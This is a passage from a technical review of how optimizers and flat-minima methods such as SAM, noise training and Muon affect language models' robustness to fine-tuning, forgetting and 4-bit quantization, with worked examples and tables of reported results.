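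Averaging the two copies gained little at low noise because they had learned very similar features, not because a loss barrier separated them. Slices of the loss surface showed broad, flat regions connecting the copies at both low and high noise. At intermediate noise, the networks between the copies performed better than either copy. The peak in merging success therefore doesn't mark the point at which two solutions begin to share a basin.

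The update rule may also affect how well models merge. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) reports on image models fine-tuned separately on eight tasks and then merged. AdamW and Muon gave nearly identical single-task accuracy, but the merged models were substantially more accurate with Muon.

### Solutions reached by different optimizers

Few studies directly test whether solutions that different optimizers reach from the same starting point share a basin. Unlearning research has found a broken connection between gradient-free and Adam solutions. The other main examples involve image and graph networks.

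Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, trained three image networks with SGD, Adam and three other standard optimizers, using the same starting weights and batches for every optimizer. High loss separated every pair of final solutions. Pairs of VGG networks disagreed on about 8% of test labels, so they weren't copies of one network with its units reordered. But early training is sensitive to small changes, which could produce the same result even if no optimizer consistently tends toward a particular kind of solution.

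In their other, more informative experiment, they switched optimizers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through training. Even with a late switch, the run ended at a different minimum from the one reached without a switch. Frankle and colleagues found that changing the data order that late no longer separates VGG networks, so the optimizer switch itself probably had an effect. But the switch changed both the step size and the update rule, and either could be responsible.

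Kaddour and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training from the same starting weights. They found a high barrier between SAM and SGD solutions on CIFAR-100, and between SAM and Adam solutions on a task of summarizing computer code. On a third task, predicting protein functions, the SAM and Adam solutions appeared to share a basin when judged by test loss.

The closest test for language models is in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), for which Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with AdamW and Muon. Even after the models' hidden units were aligned, straight lines between models from the same optimizer already had barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Adding one bend to the path cut every barrier to 0.06 or less.

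A path with one bend also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end, and at most 3.55 at the points measured between them. The stable rank of one layer rose steadily along the path, from 60.6 to 139.9. So the two optimizers produced measurably different weights within one connected region of low loss.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues also proved that the two optimizers can end up in regions that no low-loss path connects. Their example is a network with two hidden ReLU units and data in opposite pairs, $x$ and $-x$, all with a target of 1. A unit can respond to only one input in each pair, so each unit has to respond to a different one. To switch inputs, a unit must pass through a point where it responds to neither input of some pair. The other unit can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs zero for the remaining input and the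 loss is at least 0.5.

For suitable data and weight decay, if training converges to zero loss, AdamW's solutions belong to the division with the smallest maximum weight, while Muon's belong to a different division, the one with the smallest spectral norm. The proof depends on the network being narrow. In sufficiently wide two-layer networks, all zero-loss solutions form one connected set, although the subsets that satisfy each optimizer's norm limit may still be separate.

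### Barriers and the width of a basin

A barrier on the straight line between two solutions shows that they don't share a linearly connected basin, at least with their hidden units in the current order. It doesn't show how wide either basin is. In the toy network, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are equally flat despite the barrier between them. There is almost no barrier between $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$, but $(2, 0.5)$ is more than twice as sharp.

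Kaddour and colleagues found the same in a real network when they compared an SGD solution on CIFAR-100 with an average of weights from later in the same run. The two shared a basin, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 673 for the SGD solution and 265 for the average. The SAM solution's largest eigenvalue, 237, was close to the average's, but a barrier separated the SAM solution from the SGD solution.

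Merging success is not a reliable guide to flatness. Zhang, Theus and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally made merging more effective, but the top Hessian eigenvalues were also larger, which means sharper curvature. However, higher learning rates gave wider basins in two-dimensional slices through independently trained networks. Im and colleagues measured basin width along the line back to the starting weights. Adam's basins were wider than SGD's for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, but Adam's basin was the narrowest for the network trained on handwritten digits.

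If the loss rises as a parabola of curvature $\kappa$ from each of two equally good solutions and the parabolas meet halfway, the barrier is $\kappa D^2/8$, where $D$ is the distance between the solutions. A low barrier between distant solutions therefore implies low average curvature along the line between them, but not necessarily in the directions that rounding or fine-tuning may take.

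## Pretraining methods that search for flat minima

If flatness makes a model robust, then lowering the curvature during training, with everything else unchanged, should produce a model whose performance drops less when its weights change. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers curvature by minimizing the loss after a small, nearly worst-case change to the weights. Another method adds random noise to the weights during training.

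### How SAM works

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, aims to lower the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

Finding that highest point exactly would take a separate search at every step. SAM instead treats the surface as a uniform slope, on which the highest point within reach lies straight uphill. Each step then goes as follows:

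1. Compute the gradient $g_t$ on a batch of data.
2. Move the weights uphill by $\varepsilon_t = \rho\,g_t/\|g_t\|_2$.
3. Compute a new gradient at $\theta_t + \varepsilon_t$.
4. Return to $\theta_t$ and pass the new gradient to an ordinary optimizer, such as SGD or AdamW, which takes its usual step.

SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) points out that both gradients use the same batch.

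The toy network with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$ shows why this leads to flatter solutions. Plain gradient descent stops at $(2, 0.5)$ because the gradient there is zero. Suppose SAM with $\rho = 0.1$ starts just to one side of that point. Its uphill step moves the weights onto one wall of the valley, where the gradient has a component of about 0.4 across the valley and 0.018 along it. On the opposite wall, the component across the valley has the opposite sign, but the component along it is nearly the same. As training bounces between the walls, the steps across the valley largely cancel, while the small steps along it add up and move the weights towards $(1, 1)$, the flattest solution on that branch of the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$.

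The kind of curvature that SAM lowers depends on the batch size. Wen and colleagues show that SAM penalizes the largest Hessian eigenvalue when each batch contains all the data, and the trace when each batch contains one example. The one-example result is easiest to see in a network with a single output. Once the network fits an example exactly, the loss on that example curves in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of that example's Hessian equals its trace. Averaging this value over all examples gives the trace of the full Hessian. Language models are trained with batches between these extremes and don't fit every token, so neither result applies to them exactly.

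Many variants of SAM are designed to use less compute. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) lists several. LookSAM recomputes the direction of the uphill push only every few steps, and Momentum-SAM takes the direction from the optimizer's momentum, which is already in memory. The paper's own method, SOMA, adds a SAM step to Muon. It builds the push from the previous step's gradient and Muon's momentum, so $T$ training steps need $T + 1$ gradients instead of $2T$. Other variants change the direction or shape of the push. Friendly SAM subtracts a running average of past gradients, so that the push mainly follows the noise in the current batch. Adaptive SAM scales the push to the size of each weight.

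### Training under random noise

Training under random weight noise replaces the worst case with an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,L(\theta + \varepsilon) \;\approx\; \min_\theta \Big[ L(\theta) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H \Big],$$

where each entry of $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The approximation comes from the second-order expansion. In practice, one draws fresh noise for each batch, computes a single gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the original ones. This costs little more than ordinary training.

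Random noise has to be much larger than a SAM perturbation to have a similar effect, because a random direction barely overlaps with the few directions in which the loss rises steeply. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ on a model with 127 million weights has a length of about 113, whereas the length of a SAM perturbation, $\rho$, is typically 1 or less.

### AdamW and SAM in small language models

Watts and colleagues tested whether SAM makes language models more robust, using more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. The SAM runs used AdamW as the base optimizer, with $\rho = 0.05$, so they differed from the AdamW runs only in the extra uphill step. They tuned the learning rate only for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which favours AdamW.

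They then fine-tuned each model with AdamW on five datasets: code (StarCoder), mathematics problems (GSM8K and StackMathQA), instructions (Tülu-3) and text about music (MusicPile). Learning rates ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, which gave a full learning-forgetting tradeoff for each model. SAM gave the better tradeoff across model sizes, token budgets and datasets, although its models usually had a similar or slightly higher pretraining loss before fine-tuning.

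SAM's advantage was clearest in the 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens. When Watts and colleagues compared models at the same fine-tuning loss on StarCoder, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for AdamW and 0.1 for SAM. The advantage was also large on MusicPile but smallest on Tülu-3, probably because the Tülu-3 texts most resemble the pretraining data. On StarCoder, it grew as pretraining went from 12 to 192 billion tokens. It also persisted in larger models with the same number of tokens per weight.

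SAM models aren't more robust than AdamW models only because they are less fully trained. That was a possible explanation because SAM lowers the pretraining loss more slowly, and long pretraining can itself make models more fragile. But when Watts and colleagues compared 60-million-weight models that had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning, the SAM models still forgot less. On three of the datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

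SAM also did better than AdamW under weight changes that involve no new task. With 24 billion tokens of pretraining, rounding the weights to four bits raised the loss by 0.14 for AdamW and 0.08 for SAM. At the largest pretraining budgets, the rise was two to three times as large for AdamW as for SAM. SAM also did better under Gaussian noise scaled to the norm of each layer, again with the largest gap at the largest budgets.

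Elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting during fine-tuning by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for the old data. Models pretrained with SAM also had a better tradeoff than models pretrained with AdamW when both used this method.

### Learning rate and annealing

Watts and colleagues also found large effects from settings that every AdamW user must choose, without the extra training step that SAM adds. They trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, using peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003. A rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss. Higher rates gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting when the models were fine-tuned on StarCoder, and less damage from 4-bit rounding. This was true even at 0.003, where the model was worse before fine-tuning.

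They also varied the length of learning-rate annealing, which lowers the step size towards the end of training. Their schedule kept the rate constant after a short warm-up and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best tradeoff after fine-tuning. Models annealed over the last 10% also withstood 4-bit rounding better than those annealed over the last 20%. In an earlier version of the work, Watts and colleagues found that this schedule led to less forgetting than the common cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training.

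The edge of stability may explain this. The limit $2/\eta$ on the top eigenvalue is low when the learning rate $\eta$ is high. Annealing raises the limit, and a short annealing period leaves the solution less time to sharpen afterward. But this explanation is uncertain, because the image networks that Čović and colleagues trained ended up flatter, by one measure, when the learning rate fell during training.

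The comparison at matched pretraining loss covered SAM, but not peak learning rate or annealing. High peak learning rates and short annealing can both leave a model less fully trained, which might explain part of their benefit.

Because annealing mattered so much, Watts and colleagues tried using SAM only during that phase, training with AdamW for the first 90% of the run and SAM for the last 10%. This kept much of the benefit of using SAM throughout, but increased training compute by only about 10% instead of 100%.

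### SAM in a model with a billion weights

Because this recipe takes less compute, Watts and colleagues could run a larger test. They started with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. This stage, called mid-training, normally uses a smaller and more selective mixture of data than pretraining. After mid-training, the AdamW model averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM model averaged 42.9.

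Watts and colleagues then fine-tuned both models to a similar loss on each of four datasets. The SAM model's drop in benchmark scores was 31% smaller than the other model's after training on MetaMath (a set of mathematics problems), 22% smaller after StackMathQA and 35% smaller after Tülu-3. SAM gave no improvement after MusicPile, although this was one of the datasets where it had helped the small models most. The researchers don't know which properties of the data explain these differences.

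After 4-bit quantization, the SAM model lost 40% less benchmark performance, measuring both losses from the AdamW model's higher starting score. But most of the gap came from one benchmark, GSM8K, which tests school mathematics:

| Benchmark score | AdamW | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
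| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

On the other nine benchmarks, the average drop was 2.3 points for AdamW and 1.8 for SAM. SAM's advantage there is modest and comes from a single mid-training run with each method.

### Whether lower curvature explains the benefit

Watts and colleagues also tested the theory behind their experiments. For 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on StarCoder, they used the weight change $\Delta$ from each run to calculate the rise in pretraining loss predicted by the second-order expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$. They then compared this with the measured rise.

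The prediction was usually too high. It was close when pretraining was short or the fine-tuning learning rate was low, and became less accurate with longer pretraining or a higher fine-tuning learning rate. It was also more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models, and for models pretrained at higher peak learning rates.

Watts and colleagues then measured the directional curvature along $\Delta$ for models fine-tuned at a single learning rate. Curvature rose with the amount of pretraining, but it rose more slowly with SAM and was lower with SAM at every pretraining budget. A higher peak learning rate during pretraining also lowered the curvature. They conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss in the direction of fine-tuning, not by reducing how far the weights move.

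The lower curvature is good evidence that flatness plays a part, because it was measured along the direction in which the weights moved. It is weaker evidence about how much of the benefit flatness explains. The expansion is least accurate for AdamW models with long pretraining, where SAM's advantage is largest. For those models it gives a loose upper limit on the damage, so the damage may not fall as much as the limit does. The lower curvature may also partly reflect a different path through fine-tuning.

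### SAM or noise for large weight changes

SAM trains a network to withstand small weight changes in a direction that raises the loss steeply, while adding random noise during training prepares it for larger changes in a typical direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods in a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Their "GO optimizer" adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ to the weights before each gradient calculation and otherwise trains as usual.

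In a run of 300,000 steps, noise training gave a slightly higher loss on the pretraining data than AdamW, 2.97 compared with 2.94. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, this loss was lower for the noise-trained model, 3.37 compared with 3.49. The noise-trained model learned the new data about as quickly as the AdamW model, so its robustness didn't come from a failure to learn.

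Shorter runs of 40,000 steps also included SAM and continuous dropout, which applies random noise to a network's activations instead of its weights. The table gives the loss on the pretraining data after adding Gaussian noise to the weights and after fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text. The numbers in the column headings are typical changes per weight.

| Pretraining method | No change | Noise, 0.03 | C4, 0.0001 | C4, 0.0003 |
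|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 6.08 | 4.90 | 8.16 |
| SAM, $\rho = 1$ | 3.08 | 4.08 | 3.26 | 7.21 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.36 | 3.37 | 6.07 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.87 | 6.73 | 9.91 |

GO best withstood strong noise and fine-tuning that moved the weights a long way, while SAM was better when fine-tuning moved them a short way. The pattern was similar for fine-tuning on mathematics and code. But after long moves on C4, even the GO model had a loss of 6.07, which makes it nearly useless as a language model. For fine-tuning that leaves a model usable, SAM did at least as well as GO, though it used twice as much computation for the same number of steps.

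Noise tests can give the wrong ranking of training methods by resistance to fine-tuning, as the theory of directional curvature predicts. Chen and colleagues argue that resistance to Gaussian noise sets an upper limit on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model and should do less harm than random changes. Their results don't support this as a general rule. Continuous dropout made the model much more resistant to noise than AdamW did, but much less resistant to fine-tuning on C4. Fine-tuning also did more damage than noise in every row of the table when the weights moved only a hundredth as far.

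Jacobson and colleagues found a similar division in image networks, where SAM was best for weak noise and noise training was best for strong noise. The best training noise was stronger than the noise the network would later face. For the strongest test noise, $\sigma = 0.07$, training at the same level gave 59.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while training at 0.08 gave 61.4%. They also derive a bound on test loss that can be lower with stronger training noise, which raises the training loss but reduces the bound's term for the gap between training and test data.

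Jacobson and colleagues also suspected that large pushes hinder SAM mostly early in training, so they started with no push and increased it gradually. This raised SAM's accuracy under the strongest noise by 6.6 percentage points, to 60.2%. The same change raised noise training's accuracy by 3.9 points, to 65.3%, so noise training remained more accurate.

Jacobson and colleagues also simulated two kinds of analog memory chip, which store weights imprecisely. On the more precise kind, SAM reached 80.3% accuracy, ordinary SGD 79.3%, and noise training 79.0%. On the less precise kind, whose errors were about ten times as large, noise training reached 74.0%, SAM 68.4%, and SGD 65.6%. SGD also lost almost no accuracy on the more precise chip, so SAM's lead there reflects better accuracy in general as much as robustness.

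Random noise doesn't always work as a substitute for SAM's perturbation. Geetika and colleagues found that random directions did not work in practice with Muon. Whether random noise works may depend on its size, the base optimizer or the measure of success.

### Lower sharpness through overconfidence

A training method can also lower the measured curvature without making the network's function more stable. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that this is a particular problem in language models. They start from a simplified form of SAM. For a small push, SAM approximately minimizes

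$$L(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2,$$

and the gradient of the added penalty is $\rho H u$, where $u$ is the direction of the loss gradient. The Hessian is the sum of two parts:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\big)J_i \; + \; H_F.$$

Here $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for example $i$, and $J_i$ describes how the logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, change with each weight. The remaining part, $H_F$, comes from the curvature of the network's outputs.

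The expression in brackets shrinks as predictions become more certain, whether or not they are right. With two possible tokens, its entries have size $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. A network can therefore reduce its curvature by becoming overconfident. Singh and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to the penalty's gradient during training. The two contributions were similar in size in image models, but in language models the part that depends on confidence accounted for nearly all of the gradient, and the two parts usually worked against each other.

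Functional SAM uses the pushed weights only to calculate how the outputs respond to the weights. It calculates the other factor in the gradient, how the loss responds to the outputs, at the original weights. The best version also rescales the push with Adam's running averages of squared gradients. The table compares models with 24 million weights, trained on C4.

| Method | Validation loss | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
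|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Functional SAM, rescaled | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

Plain SAM had by far the smallest top eigenvalue but the highest loss. Functional SAM had the lowest loss and the smallest trace, and its loss was still lower than AdamW's at 1.2 billion weights (2.61 versus 2.63). These comparisons use equal numbers of steps, so Functional SAM used twice as much computation as AdamW. At the largest size, plain SAM became numerically unstable unless the push grew gradually, which fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that a gradual increase works better.

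The results of Singh and colleagues and of Watts and colleagues are compatible. Both found that plain SAM tends to give a slightly worse language model before any weight change, but only Watts and colleagues tested fine-tuning and quantization. Lower curvature still reduces the damage from a small enough weight change when overconfidence causes it, because the expansion holds whatever the cause. The protection could fail for larger changes, because confident wrong predictions have a high loss. The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5.

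Watts and colleagues did not separate the two parts of the curvature, so it isn't clear how much of SAM's benefit in their models comes from changes in confidence. This matters because the model's outputs may explain robustness better than curvature does, as they do in Li and colleagues' account of AdamW and Muon.

### A different optimizer or a different objective

Whether these experiments show that the optimizer affects robustness depends on what counts as an optimizer. Noise training is most naturally described as a change of objective, because it replaces the loss at one point with an average over nearby points, which any optimizer can then minimize. Chen and colleagues call their method an optimizer, but it still uses AdamW to turn the gradients into weight updates.

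SAM is harder to classify as a change of objective or of optimizer. Its stated objective is new, and it keeps the base optimizer. But in practice it never solves the inner maximization, and the curvature it penalizes depends on the batch size, which is not part of the stated objective. Ordinary optimizers can also change the effective objective. In Cattaneo and Shigida's analysis, SGD with momentum acts as if the loss included a gradient penalty.

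Experiments that vary peak learning rate or annealing length give the most direct evidence in this group that optimizer settings affect robustness, because they change only those settings and leave the loss function unchanged. SAM gives better evidence about flatness, because it targets curvature while the base optimizer stays the same. Neither result shows whether AdamW or Muon produces the more robust model. SOMA applies a sharpness penalty to Muon in much the same way that Watts and colleagues applied one to AdamW, so the penalty can be separated from the choice of base optimizer.

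## Quantization tests on models trained by six optimizers

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained language models to the same loss with six different optimizers, then quantized them all to 4 bits. Among the largest models, the one trained with Shampoo kept the most accuracy, and the one trained with Muon lost by far the most.

### Rounding a row to four bits

Their quantizer rounds each row of a matrix separately. It divides the largest absolute value in the row by 7, which gives the gap $s$ between neighbouring allowed values, and moves every weight to the nearest multiple of $s$:

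$$s = \frac{\max_j |w_j|}{7}, \qquad \hat w_i = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right).$$

The allowed values are the 15 multiples of $s$ from $-7s$ to $7s$. The table shows a row of four weights, then the same row with the first weight ten times as large.

| Row | Bits | Gap | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, −0.32, 0.18, 0.06 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 7.00, −0.32, 0.18, 0.06 | 4 | 1 | 7, 0, 0, 0 |
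| 7.00, −0.32, 0.18, 0.06 | 8 | 0.055 | 7, −0.33, 0.17, 0.06 |

Rounding leaves the large weight unchanged, but that weight makes the gap between allowed values ten times as wide, so the other three weights round to zero. Eight bits allow 255 values, enough to keep all four weights nonzero. Many quantizers reduce this effect by giving each block of 128 weights its own scale. In the largest models of Vlassis and colleagues, a single scale can cover a row of 2,304 weights or more.

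They rounded the inputs to each linear layer in the same way, treating the activations for one token as a row. Activations are often harder to round than weights, because language models tend to develop a few channels with values far larger than the rest. The smaller values in a row, which carry most of the information about the token, can then round to zero.

### Accuracy at matched loss

The six optimizers were AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD and Scion. SOAP rotates the gradients into a different set of axes, computes the update there, and rotates it back. PSGD multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices it adjusts during training. Scion takes the same kind of spectral step as Muon but allows a different norm for each layer.

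Vlassis and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. They tuned each optimizer's settings, except the learning rate, on the smallest model, then tried eight learning rates for every optimizer at each size up to 760 million weights. At 1.5 billion, they used only AdamW, Muon and Shampoo, with learning rates near the best ones for the 760-million-weight models.

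For each size, the models chosen for quantization had the same validation loss before quantization, which was the lowest that all the optimizers could reach. This loss ranged from 3.73 for the smallest models to 2.57 for the largest. The table gives the average accuracy after quantization on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33%.

| Weights | Shampoo | AdamW | Muon | Scion | PSGD | SOAP |
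|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 40.84 | 40.23 | 41.88 | 42.44 | 42.69 | 43.36 |
| 125 million | 45.68 | 45.15 | 45.23 | 46.04 | 47.39 | 46.35 |
| 350 million | 53.93 | 49.23 | 47.42 | 49.80 | 50.09 | 49.08 |
| 500 million | 55.65 | 55.17 | 50.60 | 52.14 | 54.01 | 50.91 |
| 760 million | 59.26 | 59.22 | 50.00 | 53.74 | 52.11 | 46.22 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.88 | 62.51 | 47.75 | – | – | – |

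Before quantization, Muon's 1.5-billion-weight model was the best, with an accuracy of 69.19, compared with 68.16 for Shampoo and 67.93 for AdamW. Those scores come from fully trained models, not the matched ones, so subtracting the quantized scores from them gives only a rough estimate of the drop in accuracy, about 21 points for Muon, 5 for AdamW and 4 for Shampoo. The test loss after quantization was 9.73 for Muon, 3.77 for AdamW and 3.64 for Shampoo. Muon's quantized models also stopped improving with size, and the one with 1.5 billion weights scored about the same as the one with 350 million.

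The ranking was different for small models. With 50 million weights, SOAP did best, AdamW worst and Shampoo second worst. With 125 million, PSGD did best.

Shampoo's lead over AdamW is much less certain than Muon's deficit. It was only 0.04 points at 760 million weights and 0.48 at 500 million, where Shampoo had the worst test loss of the six (5.22, compared with 3.73 for AdamW). The results cover only one random seed per optimizer and size.

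Matching the loss also leaves some differences between the models. An optimizer that learns faster reaches the common loss in fewer steps, possibly before its learning rate has decayed as far. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that quantization error grows once the learning rate decays. An earlier checkpoint should therefore have helped Muon, so this difference probably doesn't explain its result.

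### Outlier measures

The usual explanation for quantization damage is outliers, and there are two common ways to measure them. The max-to-median ratio divides the largest absolute value in a row by the median one. It is 2.8 for the first row in the rounding example and 28 for the second. Excess kurtosis is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. It is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values lie very far from the rest.

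Neither the max-to-median ratio nor the kurtosis predicted which models would quantize well. Muon had the lowest ratio of the six optimizers and Shampoo the highest, the opposite of what one would expect from their accuracy. Among the models with 760 million weights, accuracy after quantization had little or no correlation with either measure, both taken at the output of the last transformer block.

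Outliers in the weights can also be an unreliable guide to rounding damage. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) rounded only the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model at many points in its training. Late in the run, the damage from 4-bit rounding grew enormously, while the excess kurtosis of the weights, a measure of outliers, fell from 27.9 to 3.3.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

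Outlier measures describe the error that rounding introduces in one place, but later layers can amplify or shrink that error. Vlassis and colleagues therefore tracked the error through the whole network. Let $h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ be the activations after module $\ell$ in the original network, and let $h_\ell^q = f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1}^q)$ be the corresponding activations in the quantized network. The difference $\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^q - h_\ell$ arises because the module's input already contains errors and because quantization has changed the module itself.

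How much one blames on each cause depends on which change one makes first, so they average over both orders:

$$a_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1}^q) - f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1})\big) + \big(f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}^q) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)\Big],$$

$$b_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1}^q) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}^q)\big) + \big(f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)\Big].$$

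Here $a_\ell$ is the error due to the altered input and $b_\ell$ the error due to the altered module, and they add up to exactly $\Delta h_\ell$. Squaring the relative error then gives three terms:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} = \underbrace{\frac{\|a_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2}}_{A_\ell:\ \text{inherited}} + \underbrace{\frac{\|b_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2}}_{B_\ell:\ \text{new}} + \underbrace{\frac{2\langle a_\ell, b_\ell\rangle}{\|h_\ell\|^2}}_{C_\ell:\ \text{interaction}}.$$

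For example, suppose a module multiplies its input by 2 and the correct input is 1, so the correct output is 2. Quantization changes the multiplier to 2.2, and earlier errors have changed the input to 1.1. The output is now 2.42, which is 0.42 too high. The wrong input adds 0.20 with the old multiplier and 0.22 with the new one, for an average of 0.21. The wrong multiplier also adds an average of 0.21. The relative error is $0.42/2 = 0.21$, and its square is about 0.044. Of this, 0.011 is inherited through the wrong input, 0.011 is new error from the wrong multiplier, and 0.022 comes from their interaction. The interaction is large here because both errors push the output in the same direction. With thousands of activations, the interaction is near zero if the two errors point in unrelated directions.

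In the 760-million-weight models, nearly all the error at most modules was inherited. What mattered was the gain, $G_\ell = A_\ell / R_{\ell-1}$, which measures how much a module amplifies the relative error it receives. In the example, it is $0.011/0.01 = 1.1$. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and weight-rounding error $\varepsilon$, the gain is the product of two ratios:

$$G_\ell = \left(\frac{\|W + \frac{1}{2}\varepsilon\|}{\|W\|}\right)^2 \left(\frac{\cos\phi}{\cos\psi}\right)^2.$$

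The norms are spectral norms. The number $\cos\psi$ is how much $W$ stretches the correct input, as a fraction of the most it can stretch any vector of that length, and $\cos\phi$ is the same fraction for the incoming error and the matrix $W + \frac{1}{2}\varepsilon$. A layer therefore amplifies the relative error when it stretches the error more than it stretches the correct input.

The first ratio was close to 1 for every optimizer, so the second ratio accounted for almost all of the gain. Muon had the highest gain in linear layers, while AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. In the AdamW and Shampoo models, errors aligned less with the directions that the weights stretch most.

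The stable rank of the weights may help explain Muon's high gain. For an error in a random direction, $\cos^2\phi$ averages roughly the matrix's stable rank divided by its number of columns, so a matrix with a high stable rank passes on more of the error. In the GPT-2 models of Liu and colleagues, stable rank was higher under Muon than under AdamW. Vlassis and colleagues did not test this explanation, which may not account for Shampoo's low gain, because Shampoo also evens out its updates across directions.

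The error at the network's output, $R_L$, correlated strongly with accuracy after quantization. But calculating $R_L$ requires quantizing the model, so researchers can use it to explain where the damage came from but not to predict the damage from the original weights. The published correlation covers only one model size.

### Rounded activations and curvature

This experiment gives good evidence that the optimizer affects how well a model withstands 4-bit quantization at matched loss. It doesn't show that flatter minima are the reason, because Vlassis and colleagues did not measure the curvature of the loss or report results for rounding the weights alone.

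Rounding the activations adds errors that vary from token to token, which no single change to the weights would reproduce. Muon's poor result could come from the rounded weights or from the rounded activations. Li and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the weights alone also damaged Muon models more than AdamW models, which suggests that rounding the weights contributed to the poor result.

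Error gain and curvature are related. If a small error in an early layer has a large effect on the output, a small change to that layer's weights probably does too, which tends to make the curvature high. Low gain in the AdamW and Shampoo models could therefore be a kind of flatness. Testing this would require measuring each model's curvature in the direction of its rounding error. Even that might predict little, because 4-bit rounding is often too large a change for the second-order expansion to be accurate.

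### Training with rounding switched on

In quantization-aware training, the model computes its outputs with rounded weights and activations throughout training, so it can adapt to the rounding. Vlassis and colleagues used a method called QuEST, which also applies a Hadamard transform before rounding. This rotation spreads a large value over many entries. For example, it turns the row (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has no outlier.

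Muon no longer collapsed. In models with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy was 67.34 for Shampoo, 67.08 for Muon and 66.82 for AdamW. These scores were lower than with ordinary training by 0.8 points for Shampoo, 2.1 for Muon and 1.1 for AdamW. Shampoo had the smallest drop at the three largest model sizes but not at the three smallest, and no optimizer had the best accuracy at every size.

Vlassis and colleagues also fitted a curve for each optimizer,

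$$L = \frac{A'}{(\rho N)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $\rho$ is 1 for ordinary training. If $\rho$ is 0.88 for 4-bit training, a 4-bit model with a billion weights performs like an ordinary one with 880 million. The estimates were 0.879 for Shampoo, 0.863 for AdamW, 0.856 for Scion, 0.852 for Muon, 0.822 for SOAP and 0.739 for PSGD. Shampoo's lead over AdamW was smaller than the uncertainty in its own estimate (0.018). It also cost more: at 1.5 billion weights, a training step took 27% longer than with AdamW.

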